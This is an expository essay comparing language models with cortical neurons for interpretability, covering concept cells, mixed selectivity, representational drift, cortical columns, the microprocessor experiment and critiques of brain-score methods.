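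Whether learning in cortex follows the gradient matters less for interpretability than one might expect. A rule that follows the gradient closely should produce much the same neurons as backpropagation. If cortex uses a different rule, its neurons might differ too, but the simulations of prospective configuration measured learning and behaviour, not how many concepts each neuron responds to.

### Other differences from language models

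Language models also differ from cortex in ways that have little to do with credit assignment, and some of these differences make the models easier to interpret.

A transformer applies the same weight matrices to every token, as Irie and Gershman explain, and during training it processes all the positions in a passage at once. Cortex can't copy the strength of one synapse to another, but it uses the same synapses from one moment to the next, so the difference is smaller for speech, which arrives word by word. Shared weights help interpretability because a researcher can describe a neuron once and expect the description to hold throughout the text. If each of 1,000 positions had its own weights, the researcher would have to check 1,000 versions of the neuron.

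The transformer's stored keys and values give it exact access to every earlier token in its context window, but to nothing outside it. No listener can recall the last thousand words so exactly. This storage also makes the model easier to interpret, because researchers can see which positions an attention step drew on and remove one to test whether it mattered. That is harder with fast weights, whose entries overlap. The advantage is limited because a value in a later layer may already combine information from many tokens.

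A standard language model's weights stay fixed after training, while an adult's synapses keep changing. Closing this large gap in biological realism would probably make models harder to interpret. At present, a good description of a neuron in a model stays valid until developers retrain the model. If a model kept learning from its users, a neuron's function could gradually change until the description was wrong, without anyone noticing.

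An artificial neuron can excite some neurons and inhibit others, which Dale's law rules out for most cortical cells. This difference matters mainly for realism, because a designer can follow Dale's law and get the same effect by adding an inhibitory neuron. A neuron that should raise A and lower B can excite A directly and excite a second neuron that inhibits B, while still responding to the same things. Following Dale's law might make diagrams a little easier to read, since all connections from a neuron would have the same sign, but it would also add neurons.

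Standard language models have no spikes or delays. Their activations correspond only to firing rates. Ten spikes in half a second give a rate of 20 per second, whether they are evenly spaced or arrive in one burst. Real neurons can carry information in the timing of those spikes. Leaving out spike timing doesn't make a language model harder to interpret, because the model has none, but researchers who apply the same methods to the brain could miss information if they describe only firing rates.

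A child hears perhaps 100 million words before adolescence, while developers train large models on more than ten trillion, about 100,000 times as many. The extra text makes a model harder to interpret, because the model has more facts and patterns for researchers to describe, and training is more likely to put several features in one neuron. The difference also weakens the argument that a learning rule must resemble the brain's because it can learn language, since the rule may work only with more text than any child gets.

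Children also learn words while they see, touch and want things, and other people respond to what they say. A model that learns only by predicting text has none of this. Many current models also train on images and on human ratings of their answers, which narrows the difference, but a rating of a finished answer is still very different from a conversation with a parent. For interpretability, the difference mostly affects what labels mean. A neuron labelled "hot" in a text-only model responds to writing about heat. The label may predict the neuron's activity well, but researchers shouldn't assume that the neuron represents what a child learns from touching a stove.

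### When a simplification matters

All models simplify, and a model that copied every detail of cortex would be as hard to understand as cortex. But leaving out a feature is harmless only if the conclusion would still hold if that feature were added back.

Salvatori and Forasassi trained a small transformer with predictive coding, which shows that the method can train a transformer. Delays between neurons do not affect that conclusion, but they matter to the claim that cortex could learn language in the same way. Training on Wikipedia text took 400 inner iterations per update. If each iteration required a signal to cross one synapse, and this took 5 milliseconds, an update would take two seconds. Someone speaking at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute would say five more words in that time. Defending the claim about cortex requires a faster way for the network to settle, or evidence that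 synapses can delay their changes until it does.

The differences listed here don't affect the finding that sparse connections give smaller circuits, because that finding concerns only artificial networks. But nearly all of them affect the claim that a language model would be easier to interpret if it learned as cortex does. That claim assumes that researchers know the brain's learning rule, that the rule would work on a transformer's architecture and data, and that the rule, rather than other features of the brain, is what affects interpretability.

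Treating cortical and artificial neurons as equivalent units is a simplification. A single artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs and responds above a threshold can't respond only when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, while their sum would have to stay below it. That would require a negative threshold, but then the neuron would also respond when both inputs are off. An artificial network needs a hidden layer to compute this function. According to *Local processors*, a single branch of a human cortical dendrite can compute it. One cortical neuron may therefore compute what takes a small artificial network, so comparing the two systems neuron by neuron could make cortex look harder to interpret than it is.

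## Whether cortical neurons are themselves easy to interpret

Cortex has sparse connections, specialised regions and, by some measures, sparse activity. If these properties were enough to make a network easy to interpret, neuroscientists could usually work out what a cortical neuron represents by recording from it. They can nearly do this for a few neurons in the human brain.

### Neurons for people and places

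The best-known examples of neurons that seem easy to interpret come from the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and amygdala and is important for memory. Researchers record from single neurons there in patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014, *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*). According to *Perceptual and contextual awareness*, one such neuron fired in response to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Neurons of this kind, called concept cells, can also respond to a person's written or spoken name, so they don't depend on a particular image.

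Few neurons pass this test. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* describes recordings from 450 units (signals that appear to come from single neurons) in six patients with epilepsy. Only 35 responded to any of the pictures or names, though most of those responded to just one person. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 also responded to the matching written name. Seventy-one of these 86 were in the hippocampus or amygdala, so most of the evidence for concept cells comes from outside the neocortex.

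Concept cells don't always respond to only one concept. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, but not to a picture of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. *An extension of the localist representation theory* mentions a neuron for Oprah Winfrey that also responded, more weakly, to Whoopi Goldberg. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, patients looked at about 105 pictures. The neurons that responded to any of them responded to a median of two, and one responded to 18.

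With so few pictures, a neuron that responds to many unrelated things can easily appear to respond to only one. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 people, places and objects, and a neuron responds to 20 of them that have nothing in common. If researchers show 100 of the 10,000 at random, there is an 82% chance that the neuron never responds, a 17% chance that it responds to exactly one picture, and a less than 2% chance that it responds to more. Of such neurons that respond at all, about nine in ten would therefore look like concept cells. Researchers can also miss a real concept cell if they never show its preferred concept.

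A neuron's response can also depend on the task. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) recorded from 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. When the task required a comparison with a neuron's preferred concept, 33 of the neurons also responded to pictures of other things, after a delay. The label "Aniston" might still be right for such a neuron if it covers thinking about Aniston as well as seeing her, but the picture alone would no longer be enough to predict the neuron's activity.

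### Word meanings in prefrontal cortex

There is also evidence from neocortex, and it concerns language directly. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded from 287 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. The recording area includes parts of the language network. Each person heard about 130 sentences containing some 460 different words. The researchers sorted the words into nine groups, such as actions, food, animals and names, using lists of numbers that represent how words occur together in a large collection of English text.

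Of the 287 neurons, 48 (17%) responded differently to at least one group of words than to the others. Of the 19 selective neurons in the first ten people, 16 responded differently to only one group. The researchers calculated a selectivity index, which is 1 if a neuron responds to words from only one group and 0 if it responds equally to all nine. The selective neurons averaged 0.32 with one type of electrode and 0.42 with another, so most had a preference but were far from exclusive.

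A decoder that combined the activity of all 48 selective neurons identified a word's group correctly 36% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A second decoder, trained on the sentences and using only nine neurons, scored 28% on short stories with mostly new words. These results show that the preferences are real and extend to new text. But both decoders combined several neurons, which together can represent a word's group much more clearly than any one of them does.

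The neurons did seem to respond to meaning rather than sound. Their activity differed more between words that sound alike, such as "sun" and "son", than between different-sounding words from the same semantic group. Context also mattered, since the average selectivity of nine neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19 when people heard the same words in random order. The decoder was 26% accurate for the words easiest to predict from the sentence so far, but 10% accurate for the hardest, no better than chance. Some of the signal may therefore reflect what the listener expected to hear.

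The nine groups are too broad to show whether a neuron has one precise meaning. A "food" neuron might respond to both cakes and carrots, or only to things people eat at parties. Jamali and colleagues note that they don't know how neurons represent finer distinctions, or whether the same neurons would respond to pictures or written words. The other 239 neurons showed no reliable preference for any group, though they may have tracked something the researchers didn't test. Researchers can check a label for a language model's neuron on millions of words. A preference for one of nine groups, measured on 460 words, would not be enough to call that neuron monosemantic.

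### Why a useful neuron can resist a label

Some neurons are hard to label even when researchers control everything that varies in a task. Suppose an animal should press a lever when it sees a light or hears a tone, but not when both occur. One neuron is active when the light is on and another when the tone plays. A simple readout, consisting of one threshold neuron, can't solve this task from those two signals, as explained earlier. It can if a third neuron, M, is active when there is a light and no tone. The readout then computes

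tone − light + 2M

and the animal presses the lever if the result is above 0.5:

| Light | Tone | M | Result | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

There are 16 possible rules for when to press the lever in these four situations. A readout can learn 14 of them from the light and tone neurons alone, and all 16 if it also uses M.

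No label that names only one variable fits M well. "Light" covers every case in which M is active, but if the four situations are equally common, M is silent half the time the light is on. "No tone" has the same problem. "Light without tone" is accurate, but it is short only because the task has two variables.

Neuroscientists call this property nonlinear mixed selectivity and have found it in prefrontal cortex. In one experiment, two monkeys saw two different objects in sequence, chosen from a set of four, and then had to recognise the sequence or recall it. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. One neuron responded mostly when object A or D followed object C in the recall task. That description is a list of conditions rather than a concept, and it may not help predict what the neuron does in another task.

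The researchers recorded 237 neurons and estimated how many rules a simple readout could learn from them. In a larger population with the same kinds of responses, the readout could learn all of the roughly 17 million ways to sort 24 situations into two groups. Simulated neurons that each followed a single variable allowed fewer than 256 of these. The recorded neurons allowed fewer rules when the monkeys made a mistake in the recall task, even though the activity still showed which objects the monkeys had seen. This suggests that mixing variables helps the monkeys choose correctly, although the evidence is only correlational.

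The recorded neurons were active in too many situations to fit a code with a separate neuron for each of the 24 situations. Such a code would give a readout the same flexibility, and its neurons would be easy to label, but the number of neurons it needs grows quickly as variables are added. Five variables with four values each would require 1,024 neurons.

Researchers disagree about how common this kind of mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount in either area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports some prefrontal neurons that responded only to a number or only to a decision, and others that mixed the two.

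Mixed selectivity poses a different problem for interpretability than superposition does. In superposition, neurons share features because there are too few neurons, so a larger network could separate them. Mixed selectivity would be useful even in a network with enough neurons to separate the features, because the readout depends on their combination. If training forced every neuron in a layer to respond to a single variable, the model would have to compute such combinations elsewhere or lose them.

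### Responses that change over time

A correct description of a cortical neuron can also go out of date. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* describes representational drift, in which neurons change what they respond to over days and weeks, even while an animal performs a familiar task equally well in the same surroundings. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* summarises an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which neurons in the parietal cortex of mice gradually shifted the place in a maze where they were most active, although the mice had already learned the maze almost perfectly. A decoder trained on one day's activity did worse on days further from the training day.

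Behaviour can stay the same while neural activity changes, if the changes cancel out. Suppose a readout adds the activity of two neurons, which is 8 and 2 one week and 3 and 7 a month later. The sum is 10 both times, but it is no longer correct to describe the first neuron as the more active one. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses this kind of explanation, in which activity drifts mainly in directions that don't affect the readout.

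Drift also occurs in primary visual cortex, where the classic descriptions of neurons are simplest. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons' preferred angles changed over a month of imaging. According to *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, a neuron can respond stably to some stimuli while its responses to naturalistic ones change. A label checked only with simple test patterns could therefore seem more permanent than it is.

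Part of the measured drift may come from the animal's behaviour rather than from changes in what its neurons encode. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* points to arousal and running, which affect activity across many brain areas. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a mechanism that needs no change in the synapses. Either explanation would make drift less puzzling, but a label that works only when a mouse is equally alert is less useful than one that always works. Drift may also affect concept cells. The sleep experiment could not show changes over weeks, because it tested the cells only in the evening and again the next morning.

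### Columns without an agreed function

Groups of neurons might be easier to interpret than single ones, and the obvious group to study in cortex is the column. *The life of the cortical column* traces the idea to Vernon Mountcastle, who found in the 1950s that neurons above and below one another in a cat's cortex responded to similar kinds of touch. Other researchers found columns in visual cortex, and many came to regard the column as a building block that performs the same computation throughout cortex. If they were right, explaining one column would explain much about how the others work.

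In *The cortical column*, Horton and Adams (2005) reviewed fifty years of this research and came to the "disappointing realization" that the column may have no function. Much of their evidence comes from comparing animals. Rats and squirrels have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but these neurons don't form columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the columns in which neurons prefer one eye, and others had them in only part of the primary visual cortex, despite intact vision. If columns performed an essential computation, animals without them should have difficulty seeing.

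*Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (Haueis and Margulies, 2026) describes two further problems with columns. They have no clear anatomical edges. Around the smallest proposed columns, which are about 60 micrometres wide, 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away. Some cortical areas also have no columnar organisation for important stimulus properties. In *The Death of the Cortical Column?*, Haueis recommends that researchers stop treating the column as a universal building block but keep the word for several different structures that do exist.

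In *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) found clusters of neurons that prefer the eye on the same side of the head. Most researchers had thought mice lacked such maps. The clusters extended through several layers, but on a scale from −1 for that eye to +1 for the other, neurons near the cluster centres averaged −0.07, so even there the two preferences were mixed. Goltstein and colleagues say there is still no clear hypothesis about what such columns do for vision.

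Some theories assign a function to cortical columns. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) treats them as functional units 300 to 600 micrometres wide. In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, each column represents whether one feature is present, such as a line segment or the letter B. If experiments confirmed this, columns would be the monosemantic units that interpretability researchers hope for. But *Short excitatory projections promote burst activity and modular functional organization* suggests that column-like organisation may arise just because neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. Clusters on a language model's map could be by-products in the same way, so researchers have to test what the clusters do.

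### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

All these difficulties might come from poor access to the brain. Neuroscientists record from a tiny share of its neurons, usually for a short time, and rarely know how they are connected. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether better data would be enough by applying neuroscience methods to a chip whose design engineers understand completely. The chip was a simulated MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors used in early Apple, Atari and Commodore computers. Jonas and Kording could observe every transistor while the chip started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

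Engineers explain such a chip as a sequence of steps. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. Engineers can also explain how transistors form logic gates and how gates form the circuit that adds. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead to an explanation like this.

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time by leaving it permanently switched on. In 1,560 cases none of the games produced a picture, and in 186 cases exactly one game failed. Each transistor is part of a simple circuit, such as one that adds, and the games happened to depend on different circuits while starting up. A researcher who treated the chip as a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors specialise in one game, such as Donkey Kong.

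Next they measured tuning curves, which show how a neuron's activity varies with some property of a stimulus or behaviour. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five they present directly helped set it. The tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. A neuron in a language model could be mislabelled in the same way if its activity merely correlates with a concept in the test text.

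Correlations were no more helpful. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet large groups were clearly coordinated. Neuroscientists see the same pattern in the brain and often take it as a clue to how neurons interact, but here it revealed nothing about the chip's design. A method for inferring influence between parts of the chip correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but knowing about these signals doesn't explain how the chip computes.

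### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from chips to brains. Neurons are slower and noisier than transistors, work in parallel and have far more inputs. Brains also have backup systems, so losing one neuron rarely stops a behaviour. But the chip has only one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers could run any experiment on it, so in several respects it should have been easier to understand.

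The games were also poor experiments, because starting a game involves many operations at once, whereas neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability. Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more from their lesions if the chip had performed the same calculation over and over. Neuroscientists have learned a good deal about the human brain from lesions of whole regions, including that people can reason after losing most of their language.

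Another objection is that a processor runs whatever program is in its memory, so nothing specific to Donkey Kong is built into its transistors, and the search for a Donkey Kong transistor was bound to fail. In brains and language models, however, learning changes the connections themselves. Concept cells show that a neuron can come to represent something specific, so a search for a Jennifer Aniston neuron could succeed.

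These objections limit what the experiment can show about the brain, but they don't make the methods reliable. Lesions, tuning and correlations can all give clear, repeatable results that suggest the wrong explanation. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point with a thought experiment, in which hitting a hundred computers with a hammer reveals that the video card is necessary for the display, but not how the computer works. Both cases lack a theory of the mechanism that further experiments could test.

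### What complete access changes

Someone who favours brain-inspired constraints can accept all this and still expect the constraints to work in language models, where researchers can record every neuron, change any weight and repeat an experiment exactly. The chip shows that such access isn't enough by itself, but with a model researchers can also choose inputs that isolate one computation. Gao and colleagues did this with their bracket-counting circuit, then used their explanation to predict mistakes the model would make on other inputs.

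Researchers can also train two models that differ only in the number of connections and compare how hard they are to explain. Neuroscience lacks this control because nobody can grow a second cortex with dense connections. Model designers can make a constraint much stricter than it is in biology, for example by giving a neuron nine inputs instead of thousands. Sparse connections might therefore make a model easier to interpret even if cortex, which also has them, remains hard to interpret.

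This is a good reply, but it relies on measurements in models instead of evidence from the brain. Finding more concept cells in people would not make a sparse model's neurons easier to interpret if they had remained uninterpretable.

Cortex gives little support to the idea that brain-like properties make a network interpretable. It has most of the properties that designers want to borrow, yet many of its neurons have no simple label. These properties therefore don't guarantee interpretability, but they may still help, because cortex might be even harder to interpret without them.

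## What it shows when a model predicts brain activity

Researchers can also compare a language model with cortex by measuring how well the model's activity predicts brain recordings. Some treat accurate predictions as evidence that the two process language in similar ways. If they were right, understanding a circuit in a model might also help explain the brain.

### How researchers calculate the score

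Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, used a method that many later studies share:

1. People read or listen to a text while a scanner or electrodes record their brain activity.
2. The researchers run the same text through a model and record the activity of one layer.
3. Using part of the text, they fit a linear map. For each recording site, this is the weighted sum of the model's activities that best matches the recording.
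4. They apply the same weights to text they held back, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity.
5. They divide this correlation by a noise ceiling, average over sites and people, and report the model's best layer.

Only the map is fitted to brain data, while the model stays fixed. A layer of GPT2-XL, the model at the centre of this debate, has 1,600 activities, but the largest set of sentences in the study has 384. An unrestricted map can therefore fit the training sentences perfectly even if the model has nothing to do with the brain, so the test is how well the map predicts brain activity for held-out text.

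The noise ceiling estimates the highest correlation a model could reach. Recordings of the same sentence vary, and no model can predict the random part. Schrimpf and colleagues used ceilings of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20 for their three datasets. A model's score is its raw correlation divided by the ceiling, so a correlation of 0.16 would score 50% on the first dataset, 94% on the second and 80% on the third. Even a score of 100% on the first dataset would mean a correlation of 0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance in the recordings.

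The ceiling may also be wrong. Schrimpf and colleagues estimated it by predicting each person's recordings from other people's, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that this method tends to set the ceiling too low, which may explain why models often score above 100%. If the true ceiling for the first dataset were 0.40, the score of 50% would fall to 40%. When only a low estimate is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw correlation to the correlation divided by the estimated ceiling, here 0.16 to 0.50. They tested the estimators on recordings of people viewing pictures and a television episode, so the size of the error is unknown for recordings of people reading.

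### The claim that better predictors are more brain-like

Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with recordings from the language network in three datasets. In the first, people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. In the second, five patients read single sentences while electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity (electrocorticography, or ECoG). In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. GPT2-XL scored close to 100% on the first two datasets and 32% on the third.

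Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, showed no such relationship. Models with higher brain scores were also better at predicting how long people spend reading each word. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the brain understands language. However, a correlation of 0.44 leaves about four fifths of the variation in brain scores between models unexplained.

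Networks with random weights also predicted brain activity surprisingly well. An untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% across the three datasets. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer's architecture contributes to the match.

### High scores without any language

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings and found a problem with how earlier studies had chosen their held-out text. Those studies picked test sentences at random, so the training data often included other sentences from the same passage. Brain recordings change slowly. Suppose a site's readings for the four sentences of a passage are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Someone who knows the second and fourth readings can guess the third by averaging them, without knowing what any of the sentences mean.

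To measure this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contains no language. It gives sentences similar codes if they come from the same passage and unrelated codes otherwise. When the test sentences were chosen at random, it predicted the passage recordings better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. When they held out whole passages instead, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed.

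*Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* (2024) reports that models reach nearly their highest scores after training on about as many words as a child hears. The same problem undermines this result, because the study also used random test sentences, and a predictor trained on no text can do well on such a test.

With whole passages held out, GPT2-XL still predicted some brain activity, though it explained only 3–4% of the variance. Feghhi and colleagues then checked how much of this simpler predictors could also explain:

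| Predictors, added one at a time | Experiment with 384 sentences | Experiment with 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| Static word vectors | 81% | 90% |
| Separate vectors for each sense of a word | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

A static word vector is a list of numbers that stays the same wherever the word appears. The result suggests that on this dataset the score mostly reflects which words a sentence contains and where the sentence comes in the passage. Static vectors do carry meaning, so the score can still reflect what the words mean. But the way a transformer combines words, which is what makes it interesting as a theory of the brain, seems to add little.

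Sentence length and position also explained essentially all of the brain activity that the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. The model's first layer turns random inputs into outputs that are slightly positive on average, so their sum over all the words is larger for longer sentences. The model also adds a fixed random pattern for each position in the text, which makes its outputs similar for sentences at the same point in different passages. The untrained model's scores are therefore poor evidence that the architecture is brain-like.

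Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 45 models, including 36 of the original 43. When they held out whole passages, sentences or stories, next-word prediction correlated significantly with brain scores only if the analysis included two models that use static word vectors. Those two models predicted both the next word and brain activity poorly.

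Whether models that read only from left to right seem more brain-like than models that see the whole sentence at once also depends on how researchers represent the sentence. They had usually used the model's activity at the last token, a full stop, which suits left-to-right models better. Left-to-right models did significantly better in 51% of comparisons with this method, but in fewer than 10% with the average or sum over all tokens.

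Hadidi and colleagues point out that calling word position a confound can be misleading. In the ECoG recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence. A predictor that only counts words can match that rise, so we can't tell from these data whether the brain is tracking position or meaning.

### Replies and better-controlled studies

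The most detailed reply is Samuel Nastase's review of the preprint by Hadidi and colleagues, in *Open reviews* (2025). Nastase agrees that random test sentences undermine the 2021 results but warns against dismissing the whole field. Most other laboratories had held out continuous stretches of text, and larger studies, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people, had still found that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. Nastase also suspects that the 2021 choice of brain sites disadvantaged language models. The language localiser tends to select sites that respond strongly to sentences in general, but a site that responds equally to every sentence has no variation for a model to predict.

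The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed most of the interesting connections between models and brains in the three datasets to "fragile methodologies and overlooked confounds". The published version is more cautious. It reports random test splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets, and describes the wider evidence on next-word prediction as mixed but leaning positive.

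*Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the better-controlled positive results. Ten epilepsy patients with ECoG electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers mapped each model's activations to the recorded brain activity and tested the map on a continuous segment it hadn't learned from. Among models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, larger ones predicted brain activity better, up to about 7 billion parameters. The trend also held within a family of models trained on the same text. A small trained model predicted brain activity better than an untrained copy, static word vectors or features of the sound.

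This makes it hard to dismiss all brain scores as artefacts. But the study used a single story, and it took the best result over all layers for each electrode, which gives a model with 80 layers more chances at a high score than one with six. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in many ways, so we can't tell from the trend which of their computations resemble the brain's.

Studies have had less success identifying the computation that explains why models predict brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that transformers predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. The scores varied from layer to layer, but two popular explanations, how surprising each word was and how far each layer compressed its information, did not follow the same pattern.

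The score may also miss much of what modern models can do. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' brain scores tracked formal competence (knowledge of the rules and patterns of language) more closely than functional competence, which Mahowald and colleagues define as understanding and using language in the world. A high score for predicting activity in the language network is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons as people do.

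Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. A model had to beat a range of controls, reproduce how different brain sites relate to one another, and lose accuracy in specific ways when Jia removed particular information from it. It also had to come close to the level of agreement between brain recordings. None of the 146 combined results passed. The test can detect some real similarities, since recordings from different sessions usually matched when Jia compared the relationships between brain sites. But only 35 of the models' 414 basic predictions correlated positively with brain activity. Because these models predicted poorly in Jia's set-up, their failure is weak evidence about models that predict well, such as those of Hong and colleagues.

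### The same answers and activity from different algorithms

Two systems can be similar in behaviour (they give the same answers), in representation (their internal activity carries the same information) or in algorithm (they compute the answers through the same steps). Schrimpf and colleagues tested similarity in behaviour with reading times and similarity in representation with brain scores, but neither test establishes similarity in algorithm.

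Suppose two programs track how deeply nested the brackets in a text are. Program A stores one number, adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. Program B stores the whole text, and at every bracket it counts all the opening and closing brackets again from the beginning. Both give the same answers, and both hold the same number after each bracket. A linear map from one number to the other would have a correlation of 1 on any new text. The difference appears only when someone interferes, here by adding 1 to the number that each program holds after the second bracket:

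| | ( | ( | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs, undisturbed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Program A, disturbed | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Program B, disturbed | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Program A carries the mistake forward, while program B corrects it at the next bracket. Someone who could also record program B's stored text could tell the two apart without interfering with either. But a brain score measures only whether the model's activity predicts the recordings, so anything else the model stores, such as a transformer's keys and values, doesn't lower the score.

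Real recordings can also mislead researchers about the algorithm. Earlier studies had found that a word's vector predicts brain activity up to two seconds before the word begins, and does so better for predictable words, which looked like the brain anticipating the word. *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in new brain data, and found them again after replacing the brain data with the sound of the speech, which can't anticipate anything. Neighbouring words are related ("Holmes" is a good clue that the previous word was "Sherlock"), so a brain that only registered each word as it came would show the same pattern.

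Language models could match brain activity because both use features that are useful for many language tasks. Antonello and Huth's *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) proposes that training on next-word prediction leads models to discover such features. The brain could use the same features without having learned them by predicting words. It may still predict words. People read unexpected words more slowly, for example, which is separate evidence for prediction.

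A high score on properly held-out text therefore supports only the claim that some of the information in the recordings is also present in the model, in a form that a linear map can extract. If simple predictors can't match the score, that information goes beyond word counts and positions. Showing that the brain and the model share an algorithm would require interventions like the one on the two programs, but researchers can rarely change a particular signal in a person's brain.

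*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. The models became worse at language tasks, especially those involving meaning and grammar, and the researchers concluded that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation is that recordings of people reading reflect the meaning and grammar of the text, so a model trained to predict them badly has to lose some of that information. It would then do worse on these tasks however the brain computes meaning and grammar.

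*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested the reverse, training models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to make their activity more similar to fMRI recordings. This did not make the models better at preferring grammatical sentences. Their similarity to the recordings rose, but training on shuffled brain data produced most of the same increase. The similarity specific to the real recordings was only 5–13% of the highest the data allowed. The experiment used one dataset of 627 sentences and one measure of similarity, so other kinds of brain data might still help.

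### Brain scores and interpretability

A brain score can't show whether a model's neurons are easy to interpret, because the linear map can undo the mixing of features, just as the next layer of a linear network can. In the earlier example of "plural" and "past tense" neurons, let the two activities be a and b, and suppose a brain site responds with 3a + b. If a second model mixes the features, with activities m₁ = a + b and m₂ = a − b, the map only needs different weights:

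2m₁ + m₂ = 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b

With ordinary linear regression, both models get exactly the same score, although only the first has neurons with a single meaning. A high score for a brain-inspired model such as *TopoLM* therefore would not show that its design had made it easier to interpret.

Interpretability methods can help explain a model's score for predicting brain activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) split the activity of GPT-2 XL into labelled features and used different groups of them to predict brain activity. The model captured only about 9% of the total variance, and features related to meaning accounted for 88% of that. About 11% of the features labelled as semantic were mislabelled, but the rest still predicted brain activity better than randomly chosen features. This shows which kind of information produces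 the score, but not how GPT-2 XL computes that information or whether the brain computes it the same way.
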